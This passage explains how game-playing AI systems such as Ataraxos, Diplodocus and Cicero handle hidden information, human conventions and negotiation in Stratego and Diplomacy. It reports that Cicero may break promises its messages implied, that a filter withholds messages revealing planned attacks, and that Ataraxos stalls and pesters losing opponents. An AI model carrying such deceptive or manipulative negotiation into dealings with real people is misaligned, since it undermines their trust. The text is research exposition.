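1. It draws a sample of possible enemy armies from the belief network. With 20 legal moves available, it draws about 50.
2. It tries every legal move against every sampled army. The simulator plays each case forward until the two sides have made 40 moves between them, with the move network choosing for both.
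3. The value function scores the positions reached, and the program averages the scores for each legal move.
4. The program shifts the move network's original probabilities towards the moves with higher averages and picks a move at random from the result.

The last step uses the formula

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a)\propto\Big[e^{q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi(a)^{\beta}\Big]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where $q(a)$ is the average score of move $a$, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The term $\rho(a)$ is the move's probability under the random reference policy, $\pi(a)$ is its probability under the move network, $\alpha$ is 0.002 and $\beta$ is 0.02. Suppose two moves are equally likely under both policies and the search scores one of them 0.022 higher, which is about one percentage point in the chance of winning. That move becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

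The constant $\beta$ keeps the program close to the move network's policy. Sokota and colleagues tested its importance with Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 per cent. Ataraxos was rated 2218 with the full search, 2095 with no search, and 1733 with $\beta$ set to zero. The search uses a copy of the move network as the simulated opponent, so an unrestrained search finds moves that exploit the copy's quirks but fail against anyone else. Anyone who plans against a model of a rival and trusts the model completely runs the same risk.

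Pluribus planned for every hand it might hold, but Ataraxos searches only with the army it has. To remain hard to read, it stays close to a policy that self-play has already balanced. Like Pluribus, it assumes that the opponent has been playing as it would have in the opponent's place.

The learned estimates helped less than one might expect. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the belief network with probabilities that assume the opponent arranged and moved the pieces at random, the rating fell from 2218 to 2148, and the margins of error for the two ratings overlap slightly. One likely reason is that the move network receives the same history as the belief network, so it can account for what the hidden pieces probably are without explicit estimates, as DeepNash's network had to do.

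### Results against people

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and has ranked first for more than 600 weeks. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks for a fee of $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

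The program also played visitors at the 2025 world championship, and three of the four top-ranked players at Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

| Game | Opponent | Ataraxos's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Stratego | Championship visitors | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Barrage, without search | Axel Hangg | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Barrage, without search | Sébastien Crot | 36 | 12 | 2 |
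| Barrage, without search | Niemeijer | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Barrage, with search | Niemeijer | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Sixteen of the Stratego games against Niemeijer had a winner. If the two sides had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have won 15 or more of them about once in 3,900 such matches. The games were not really independent because Niemeijer was learning as he played, but his learning should have helped him. The result meets the superhuman standard more clearly than Pluribus's did. The Barrage results also show that the program could beat leading players without the belief network, which the version without search did not use.

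Players noticed that Ataraxos used some common bluffs less often than people do, but also tried bluffs that people consider far too risky. When it was losing, it stalled and pestered its opponent in ways that some players found rude.

The same general approach has worked in other games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, scoring it only on wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Sokota and colleagues also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but every player was a copy of Ataraxos, so the scores do not show how well it would cooperate with people.

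### When nobody reveals the answer

Sokota and colleagues give financial markets, military conflict and negotiations as examples of settings with hidden information, and Zewe suggests that the system could be adapted to business negotiations or cybersecurity. In their conclusion, Sokota and colleagues are more cautious and limit the promise to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

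Training the belief network requires a simulator that supplies the hidden facts as well as the next position. In wage talks, the employer may know the highest wage it would pay, but the union may never find out. If they reach a deal, the union learns only that the limit was at least as high as the agreed wage. Even after a thousand rounds of talks, the union would have no record of the limits themselves, so it couldn't train a network to estimate them.

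Even in Stratego, the belief network learned from games between copies of the program and never trained on an army that a person had arranged. Sokota and colleagues randomly disabled parts of the network during training, a standard technique called dropout, to help it cope with unfamiliar opponents. Wrong guesses probably also did less damage in Stratego, because a policy close to equilibrium loses little even to an opponent whose army it has misjudged. Every army has the same 40 pieces, so the possibilities were known in advance, whereas a rival in business or war may be hiding something that nobody thought to list.

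*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) tests how well a language model can learn a game when its hidden information is never revealed. The model writes code that reproduces the game and infers its hidden state, learning partly from records of past play. In the "closed deck" condition, these records never include the hidden cards or what the other players did. The method did worse than when the records included this information, and it struggled to learn the rules of gin rummy. It still did better across several games than language models that chose their moves directly.

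Outside games, the truth about a rival sometimes comes out later, through a court case, an audit or an archive. These disclosures are rare and unrepresentative. An estimator trained on companies that ended up in court, for example, may be unreliable for companies that didn't.

Another option is to train on the rival's next visible actions, which are plentiful and easy to check. The union could learn to predict the employer's next offer. But until a strike begins, an employer that cannot pay more may make the same offers as one that is bluffing, and the union needs to tell them apart before it calls a strike.

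## Diplomacy without talk: why self-play needed human games

Ataraxos could treat every opponent as a copy of itself because a policy close to equilibrium loses little to any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. But Diplomacy players need one another's help, and a program whose only allies have been copies of itself may not have learned how people offer or ask for it.

Researchers first studied this problem in no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages. (The version with free private messages is called full-press.) No-press players still communicate through their orders. They can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, *No Press Diplomacy*, 2019).

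### Many stable conventions

Suppose Germany has an army in Munich, and France and Italy each have one next door, in Burgundy and Tyrolia. France and Italy can drive the German army out, but only if one moves in and the other supports that exact move.

| | Italy attacks | Italy supports a French attack |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | Germany keeps Munich | France takes Munich |
| **France supports an Italian attack** | Italy takes Munich | Germany keeps Munich |

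Suppose two neighbours of Germany both gain from weakening it, and can take Munich if one attacks and the other supports. Either country can be the attacker in equilibrium, because a player who changed orders alone would spoil the attack. A program that trains with copies of itself might learn that the western neighbour always attacks. This would work every time in training but fail with a human ally who expected the opposite. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues give this need to coordinate orders as one reason Diplomacy may have many incompatible equilibria.

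Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. If such a game has two equilibria and each player follows a different one, the result is still an equilibrium with the same value, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. But in the Munich example, mixing equilibria this way produces either two attacks that block each other or two offers of support and no attack.

A stable solution of this kind is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is an example. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten simulated drivers at a time to cross a grid, and different training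 runs settled on different sides of the road. The drivers scored well with the partners they had trained with and worse with drivers who used the other side. Lerer and Peysakhovich then added to the training a few observed actions from the group a driver would join. A driver could not have learned to drive by imitating so few actions, but they made self-play much more likely to settle on that group's convention.

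### Imitation and search

Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 human games of Diplomacy and used them to train DipNet, an imitation policy, meaning a neural network that predicts the orders a person would give. They then trained DipNet further by self-play. The share of its support orders that went to other players' units rose from 7.4 to 9.1 per cent, but the share of those orders that made the difference between success and failure fell from 10.2 to 5.3 per cent, so self-play had made the program worse at cooperating.

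Gray and colleagues got much better results by adding search to an imitation policy. Their program, SearchBot, took each player's most likely actions from the imitation policy and used regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among those actions for the current turn. It assumed that everyone would follow the imitation policy afterwards. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot averaged 26.6 per cent of the score, compared with one seventh, or 14.3 per cent, for an average player. It ranked 17th of 901 players.

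SearchBot relied on human games for its candidate actions and its value function, so its success did not show whether a program needs human games or whether they are just a convenient starting point.

### DORA: no human games at all

Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with DORA, which started from random networks and never saw a human game. An action in Diplomacy is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units, and there are often more than $10^{20}$ to choose from, so DORA could not try them all. On each turn of self-play it did the following:

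1. A proposal network suggested up to 50 candidate actions for each player.
2. Regret matching found an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, with the value function scoring the positions they led to.
3. The program altered the orders of a few neighbouring units in the best candidates. If an altered action did better against the equilibrium, it became a candidate too.
4. Training adjusted the value function to predict the value of the equilibrium, and the proposal network to suggest the actions in it.

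The researchers first tried DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and rules. Five leading players of this version, including the one ranked first on the website, played 26 games against it and could practise as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, the harder side. It averaged 87 per cent overall, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. This was superhuman play, but DORA was still far from equilibrium, since a program trained to exploit it won about nine games in ten.

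Self-play therefore failed in Diplomacy for some reason other than the number of possible actions. In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the two programs were equally strong, the single copy would score 14.3 per cent.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
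| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot was almost helpless among DORAs. The best evidence that conventions were the problem comes from matches between two DORAs that used the same method and differed only in their random starting numbers. Each did badly when it played alone against copies of the other. If one had simply been more skilled, it would have had the advantage in both matches.

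The program that started from human games did very well among SearchBots, but further self-play lowered its score from 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates to 28.4 per cent after 300,000. The score fell even though the researchers had limited the drift from human play by letting only the original human policy propose actions during training games.

A year later, a retrained DORA played against people instead of SearchBot, in the tournament that *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes. It played 50 games, each against six humans. Its average score was 13 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The result was close to average, but poor for a method that had beaten the best players of the two-player version.

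Three expert players reviewed some of DORA's games without knowing which program had played them. One wrote that DORA didn't account for vindictiveness and, as Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. He also saw it make easily avoidable blunders when it was working alone, so unfamiliar conventions probably explain only part of its weakness.

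### piKL: a price on leaving human play

Starting from human games was not enough because self-play could drift away from them. The algorithm piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced, instead makes human play a permanent part of what each simulated player is trying to achieve. Let $\tau_i$ be the imitation policy for player $i$, $\pi_i$ the policy the player chooses, $\pi_{-i}$ the other players' policies and $u_i$ the expected score. Player $i$ maximises

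$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)=\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the player does exactly what the imitation policy predicts, and it grows as the player favours actions that people rarely choose. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Training or search with this penalty is called human-regularised.

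Suppose for a moment that the other players' policies are fixed, and let $Q(a)$ be the average value of action $a$ against them. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. This means that $Q(a)-\lambda\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ has to be the same for every action, which gives

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

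Each action's probability is therefore proportional to its probability under the human policy times $e^{v/\lambda}$, where $v$ is the action's value. Ataraxos's search uses much the same formula, but stays close to a policy from self-play rather than a human one.

For example, suppose people in a certain position attack their neighbour 10 per cent of the time and support them the other 90 per cent, and the value function assigns 1.0 to attacking and 0.8 to supporting.

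| $\lambda$ | Weight on attacking | Weight on supporting | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.1\times e^{1}=0.27$ | $0.9\times e^{0.8}=2.0$ | 12% |
| 0.1 | $0.1\times e^{10}\approx 2{,}200$ | $0.9\times e^{8}\approx 2{,}700$ | 45% |
| 0.02 | $0.1\times e^{50}$ | $0.9\times e^{40}$ | over 99.9% |

When $\lambda$ is 1, the player behaves almost as people do, and at 0.02 it nearly always takes the more valuable action. Attacking becomes the more likely choice once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.09.

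The penalty is also why the player mixes the two actions at 0.1. Always attacking would have a value of 1.0 but a penalty of 0.23, leaving 0.77. Playing exactly as people do would have a value of 0.82 and no penalty. The 45 per cent mixture has a value of 0.89 and a penalty of 0.04, leaving 0.85, the most any policy can achieve here.

In a real position the values are not fixed, because what an attack is worth depends on what the other six players do. The Diplomacy version, piKL-Hedge, therefore repeats the calculation for all seven players:

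1. It takes up to 30 of the most likely actions for each player from the imitation policy.
2. Each player draws an action at random from their current policy.
3. For each candidate action, the program computes what the player would have scored against the actions the others drew, using the value function, and updates the action's average value.
4. Each player's policy changes according to the formula, and the program returns to step 2.

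In the early rounds the averages rest on only a few draws, so the algorithm reacts to them cautiously. It replaces the formula with

$$\pi^{t}(a)\propto\exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda}\right\}$$

where $t$ counts the rounds and $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero, at which point this becomes the simpler formula. Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the divergence from the imitation policy is at most a constant divided by $\lambda$. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies also approach an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as $\lambda$ does.

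The researchers tested how well each program predicted people's orders in 226 games it had not trained on, and how well it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, which sets a small penalty for departing from the imitation policy, it did slightly better on both measures than search without a penalty. DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders.

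### Diplodocus and a range of players

People differ in how closely they follow common habits, but using a single $\lambda$ models them all the same way. Diplodocus, the program that came first in the 2022 tournament, therefore replaces it with a probability distribution, in a method called DiL-piKL. In each round of the calculation, every player draws a $\lambda$ at random, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A player with a high $\lambda$ acts much as the imitation policy predicts, while one with a low $\lambda$ tries to raise its score.

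The effect is clearest when two actions are nearly equal in value. Suppose attacking in the earlier example is worth 0.81 instead of 1.0, and supporting is still worth 0.8. Players with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would attack 11 per cent of the time, those with 0.01 would attack 23 per cent of the time, and those with either of the two lower values would almost always attack. A player who didn't know their neighbour's $\lambda$ should expect an attack about 59 per cent of the time.

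Diplodocus planned against this mixture but normally chose its own action with $\lambda$ at 0.0001. It therefore modeled the other players as following human habits, while its own choices were only very weakly tied to those habits. On the first turn it used higher values of $\lambda$ to make its openings varied and more like people's.

The developers also used DiL-piKL in training. They kept most of DORA's training procedure but used DiL-piKL in place of its equilibrium search, and they kept the imitation policy fixed. The value function therefore learned to estimate how good a position is when strong players who still behave somewhat like people play out the rest of the game. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with $\lambda$ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

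A seemingly simpler method, used by a program called BRBot, is to assume that everyone else follows the imitation policy and choose the best reply to it. Its weakness is that it trains against the imitation policy's mistakes, including bad moves that people seldom make. In games among programs, BRBot averaged 18 per cent of the score, while Diplodocus-Low averaged 29 per cent and Diplodocus-High 28 per cent.

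### The tournament

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. The organisers paid participants by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion.

| Participant | Rank by Elo rating | Average score | Standard error | Games |
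|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 points | 50 |
| Highest-rated human | 2 | 25% | 6 points | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 points | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 points | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 points | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. One person averaged 35 per cent over two games, and another scored 29 per cent in a single game.

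These results put Diplodocus at the level of the expert players in the tournament, but its developers say the margins of error are too large to show that it outperforms the best people, or even that it is better than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much larger, and human regularisation is the most likely reason, since Diplodocus kept most of DORA's training method.

The three expert reviewers each chose a Diplodocus program as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they agreed on little else. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and summed up Diplodocus-High as "practical" and "boring". Another called Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

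### How far human games limit a program

A program that only imitates people tends to be weaker than the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues point to a chess program trained on the moves of players rated between 1900 and 1999, which appears to play worse than that group's average except in very fast games. One likely reason is that it copies the moves without the planning behind them. Adding search guided by the same imitation policy raised the share of human moves it predicted from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent and made it much stronger.

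In piKL, $\lambda$ sets how strongly human games constrain the program's choices. If people choose one action almost always and another once in a million times, the formula makes the rare action more likely only when its value is higher by at least $\lambda\log(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about $13.8\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, this is more than the entire score of a game, so the program would never prefer the rare action. With $\lambda$ at 0.0001, the value Diplodocus normally used for its own moves, an advantage of about 0.14 per cent of the total score is enough.

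Human games therefore placed few direct limits on Diplodocus's own choices. It learned conventions from those games and used its value function and search to improve on human play. One expert reviewer noticed that Diplodocus-Low sometimes made moves that he would not have expected from a person but that were stronger than a person's. The tournament was too small to show whether the same method could produce clearly superhuman play with human allies.

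Later work has used the same approach to train language models. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used DipNet as the imitation policy and piKL-Hedge to estimate action values, then trained a language model on the results. In no-press games against other programs, the model scored higher than the move-choosing part of Cicero, which also uses piKL. The paper estimates that it needed 1.5 per cent as much training data.

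Studies of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, have found the same problem as in Diplomacy. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), programs trained without human regularisation scored well with copies of themselves but coordinated poorly with a program that imitated people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies piKL to Hanabi, using a range of $\lambda$ values to represent players of different skill and keeping the imitation policy fixed to prevent drift.

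A program may need very little human data to learn a convention. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars with the equivalent of about 60 years of self-play, then tested each car in traffic replayed from recordings of human drivers. Cars trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of tests. Adding a penalty for straying from a policy trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7 per cent. Cars trained only to imitate the same 30 minutes caused a collision in 12.5 per cent of tests.

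But the cars with human data left the road more often, so the share of trips they completed safely hardly changed. The test was also weaker than a game with people, because the recorded drivers could not react to the car.

The driving result suggests that this part of the method could work outside games when there are records of how people behave. But the records supplied only one of the things that self-play lacked, knowledge of what other people expect. Both Diplodocus and the cars still learned from a simulator and a score. The simulator let them learn what happens when they depart from human habits, which records of those habits cannot show.

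The records also have to come from situations similar to the one the program will face. DipNet had more than 150,000 games to learn from, nearly 90 per cent of them on the same map, and the people in the tournament were playing that same game. A government in a crisis has few precedents, most involving different leaders and weapons. Its rival can study the same precedents and deliberately do something else.

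## Cicero: negotiation tied to planned moves

Diplodocus could coordinate with people only through its orders. Cicero played full-press Diplomacy, in which players arrange most of their joint attacks in private messages, so it also had to write to people and judge how much to trust their replies. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Many were about exact moves, so a mistake in one message could spoil an attack or drive an ally away.

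Bakhtin and colleagues divided Cicero's work between two parts. A planner, built on the human-regularised search that Diplodocus used, decides what to do, and a language model called the dialogue model writes messages that express the plan. The intent connects the two parts and consists of the planned moves of sender and recipient on which a message is based.

### One turn

Suppose Cicero is playing France and is about to write to England. It goes through these steps:

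1. **Predict.** A network trained on human games reads the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, and estimates which orders each player is likely to give.
2. **Plan.** The planner adjusts these predictions towards orders that would benefit the player giving them. It then picks the orders for France that do best on average against the adjusted predictions.
3. **Choose an intent.** The French half of the intent is the set of orders that Cicero has just picked. The English half is a set of orders that England might plausibly give and that would help France.
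4. **Write.** The dialogue model generates several candidate messages that fit the intent, the board and the conversation so far.
5. **Filter.** Other programs discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position.
6. **Send and replan.** Cicero sends one of the remaining messages. It recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message.
7. **Submit.** When time runs out, Cicero plays the orders from its latest plan.

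In fast games, steps 1 to 5 took between 10 and 30 seconds (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

The planner considers 35 possible sets of orders for each player. Diplodocus ran its calculation for all seven players at once, but Cicero runs a separate one for itself and each other player as a pair, because the talks are private. If Cicero, as Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France has not seen the message, so the prediction for France should not change. Cicero then merges its six predictions, allowing for deals that the other players may have made among themselves.

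When Cicero picks its own orders, it gives a small bonus to those that fit its messages. Orders that are ten times as likely in light of its conversations get a bonus worth about 0.7 per cent of a game's total score. The bonus therefore decides between orders with similar expected scores, but Cicero will depart from what its messages suggested if it expects to gain more than the bonus.

Cicero chooses the other player's half of the intent from orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely ones. Suppose Cicero is playing France and estimates a 50 per cent chance that England will stay put, a 20 per cent chance that it will support a French attack and a 3 per cent chance that it will abandon London. The last option falls below the 5 per cent cut-off, so Cicero doesn't propose it, however much it would gain from it. Cicero also checks the options against a model of what people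 tend to propose at that point in a conversation. From those that pass both tests, it chooses the one with the highest value for itself, which here would probably be the support for its attack.

A separate model decides whether Cicero should write to a player. On the website where the researchers got their data, the top 5 per cent of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average, so a model that copied the average player would have written too little. The researchers therefore added rules, such as having Cicero try to write to every player at the start of each turn in the first two game years.

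### France offers England a truce

Bakhtin and colleagues use one position to show how messages affect Cicero's plan. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, and both would be better off if they stopped. Cicero has asked whether England wants to "call this fight off", which would free England to deal with Russia and France to deal with Italy. The researchers then gave Cicero three different replies.

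| England's reply | Cicero's response |
|---|---|
| England will leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. | Cicero puts the chance that England will withdraw at 85 per cent. It pulls back its fleet as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast. |
| England refuses because France has been fighting it all game and may betray it. | Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent. It attacks Edinburgh with its fleet and keeps its armies on the coast. |
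| England will leave the Channel if France moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. | Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving Kiel and Holland would expose it to attack. |

The third reply sounds as friendly as the first, and Cicero never explicitly estimates whether a message is deceptive. It uses the message to predict what people would do after such a conversation, and its planner then checks whether the predicted orders would be good for the players giving them. The planner rejects a proposal that would leave France open to attack because that proposal has a low value for France.

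Without the planning step, Cicero would have been easy to fool. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which the network trained on human games gave England a 94 per cent chance of shipping an army to Norway. They then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the network's estimate of the chance of a move to Belgium was now 85 per cent. In human games, people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the network had learned that thanks and compliance go together, but not that the agreement causes both.

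### Training the dialogue model

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It first learned from internet text, and the researchers then trained it on 12,901,662 messages from 40,408 games played on webDiplomacy.net, a website where people play for fun. For each message, the model received the information the sender had when writing it, including the board, recent orders and all the sender's conversations, along with the sender's skill rating from one to five. Training made the model more likely to produce the message the person had sent. During play, the researchers always set the rating to five so that the model would imitate better players.

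A model trained only to predict what people write can produce fluent messages, but there is no reason to expect it to negotiate better than they do. The training games also came mostly from "fairly weak players", as Noam Brown, who worked on both Pluribus and Cicero, said in No Priors' *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*. Intents were meant to remove this limit. If the model learns which messages go with which plans, the planner can supply a better plan than the people in the data would have found, and the model can still express it as a person with that plan might have.

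Bakhtin and colleagues gave the model different plans for England in the same position. The model generated a request for France's support when the plan was to land an English army in Belgium with French help, and an offer of support when the plan was to help France take Belgium.

Intents also left the dialogue model with much less to learn about the rules. The planner considers only legal orders, so a dialogue model that follows its intent is less likely to propose an illegal move.

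### Labelling messages with intents

The human messages came without intents, so the researchers had to infer them. Labelling each message with the orders the two players later gave would fail if the sender was lying or if later messages changed the plan. For example, if Austria promised to support Italy and then attacked it, labelling the promise with the attack would teach the model to write friendly promises when the planned move is an attack.

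The researchers instead trained a second network, the intent model, to predict orders from conversations, using only turns in which the players seemed to have told the truth. To find these, they calculated how likely a player was to complain at the start of the next turn with a phrase like "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5 per cent of turns where such a complaint was most likely.

They then used the intent model to label every message in the data. To deal with changes of plan, they cut off each conversation at the message they were labelling. They also added an invented exchange in which both players said they had entered the orders, so the intent model would treat the proposal as settled.

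Brown and colleagues tested the labels on 194 messages they matched to orders by hand. A basic version of the intent model included the right orders 77 per cent of the time. Starting from a network already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87 per cent. Adding the invented agreement raised it to 93 per cent, and removing suspected lies raised it to 97 per cent.

The lies stayed in the dialogue model's training data, but with different labels. A false promise of support was now labeled "support", so the model learned to write such promises when Cicero planned to give support. This made Cicero's messages more likely to match its plans, though it could still change its plans after sending them.

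### Did intents improve the messages?

Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 positions. One version received only the conversation, another also received the game state, and the full version received intents as well.

| Version | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
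| With game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With game state and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Messages became more consistent with the board mostly because the model could see the game state. Intents helped most clearly by making messages fit the plan more often. Only ten more messages out of 126 were rated high quality, a difference that could be chance. The raters had co-written the paper and had chosen the positions for being interesting, although they did not know which version had produced each message.

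Simulated games did not show that intents help Cicero win. Cicero averaged 32.0 per cent of the score against six copies of an agent that imitated human players. Without intents or filters it averaged 35.5 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Brown and colleagues attribute such results to a flaw in the imitation agents, which had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well. The agents therefore responded mainly to the number of messages and little to their content. Removing the filters let Cicero send more messages. A version that sent about four times as many scored 50.4 per cent.

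Dropping intents and filters made no difference against six copies of Cicero either. The version without them averaged 14.5 per cent, compared with the 14.3 per cent expected from equal players. The case for intents therefore rests on the quality ratings and on the argument for controlling what the model talks about. The researchers did not test a version without intents in the league.

### The filters

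The dialogue model still made mistakes, so Cicero checked each message before sending it. It used sixteen classifiers, networks that sort messages into categories, to detect nonsense. The researchers trained them to distinguish real messages from versions with errors, such as a wrong place name or a miscounted number of armies. Cicero rejected a message if any classifier gave it a high enough probability of being nonsense. In a test on 362 messages, the classifiers caught 83 per cent of the nonsense, but in live games they rejected 53 per cent of the messages they checked.

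Another filter looked for messages that contradicted the intent. It rejected a message if it calculated that sending it would make Cicero's planned orders seem much less likely. In a set of 1,013 messages, it caught 65 per cent of the contradictory ones but also rejected 24 per cent of the others. But only 20 messages in the set were contradictory, so the 65 per cent figure represents about 13 messages. The researchers had also used the same set to choose the filter's threshold.

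Cicero based its messages on intents, the orders it meant to give, so it could reveal an attack to the victim. The last of the main filters was meant to prevent this. The program took eight candidate messages, predicted how the recipient would act after each one and estimated how well Cicero's planned orders would then do. If the estimates for the best and worst candidates differed enough, it dropped the worst three and chose at random from the rest. The researchers set the threshold so that this would happen about 15 per cent of the time. Experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 situations and preferred the accepted one in 62 per cent of the cases where they had a preference.

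Some errors still got through. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero, as Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later wrote that it was "not a fan" of the move. Italy pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea.

### Self-play without conversation

The planner evaluates positions with a value function that the researchers trained by self-play. The copies of the program exchanged no messages during these games, because simulating the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

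Players coordinate their orders by talking, so a program that leaves out talk can misjudge their joint moves. Suppose Germany has agreed to support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich, and people choose each option half the time. A program that predicts the two countries separately will expect Germany to support one move while France makes the other in half of all cases, so it will underestimate what the two can do together.

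Self-play had no conversation, so Cicero's developers trained one imitation policy to predict the orders of all seven players jointly, from the board and recent orders alone. In human games, France's and Germany's orders usually match because the two players have talked. The joint policy learned that their orders match without seeing their messages, and it took the place of conversation in self-play.

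Bakhtin and colleagues also had to keep these patterns while the program improved on human play. In their method, the probability of a joint action $a$, which consists of orders $a_i$ for each player $i$, is

$$p(a)\propto\tau(a)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is the joint imitation policy, $Q_i(a_i)$ is the average value of player $i$'s orders, and $\lambda$ again sets how closely the program stays to human play. In training it was 0.03.

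Suppose France and Germany each value the attack on Munich 0.02 more than the attack on the Ruhr. The exponential makes the Munich plan $e^{0.04/0.03}$, or about 3.8, times as likely as the Ruhr plan, so its probability rises from 50 to 79 per cent. The mismatched orders, which people almost never give in this example, remain almost impossible.

With 35 options for each player, there are more than 60 billion joint actions, so the program worked with small random samples. On each turn of self-play, it estimated the improved joint policy and drew all seven players' orders from it. Training then moved the value function towards the calculated values and a policy network towards the improved policy. The imitation policy stayed fixed, as it had for Diplodocus.

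Brown and colleagues compared this new value function with one trained by the older method behind Diplodocus, which treats players' orders as independent. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, a program scored 55 per cent with the new value function and 47 per cent with the older one. Among agents that acted independently, it scored 22 per cent with the new function and 26 per cent with the older one. One would expect this if the new function had learned how much private deals are worth.

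Self-play also improved Cicero. Its score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0 to 25.8 per cent when its value function was trained only on human games.

The outcome score therefore trained Cicero's judgement of moves and positions, but not its language. The dialogue model learned to imitate messages people had written, and training did not make a message more likely because it had won over an ally or led to a better result. The score affected the wording only indirectly, when the planner chose an intent or the last filter rejected a message. Go programs found new strategies because training rewarded whatever won, but Cicero's training did not reward it for finding new ways to persuade people.

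The separation of language from strategy also depended on the rules of Diplomacy. The researchers could label a message with an intent because the most important promises in the game are about orders, which come from a fixed list. Offers in trade talks can't be labeled this way because no such list exists for them.

### Forty games in a league

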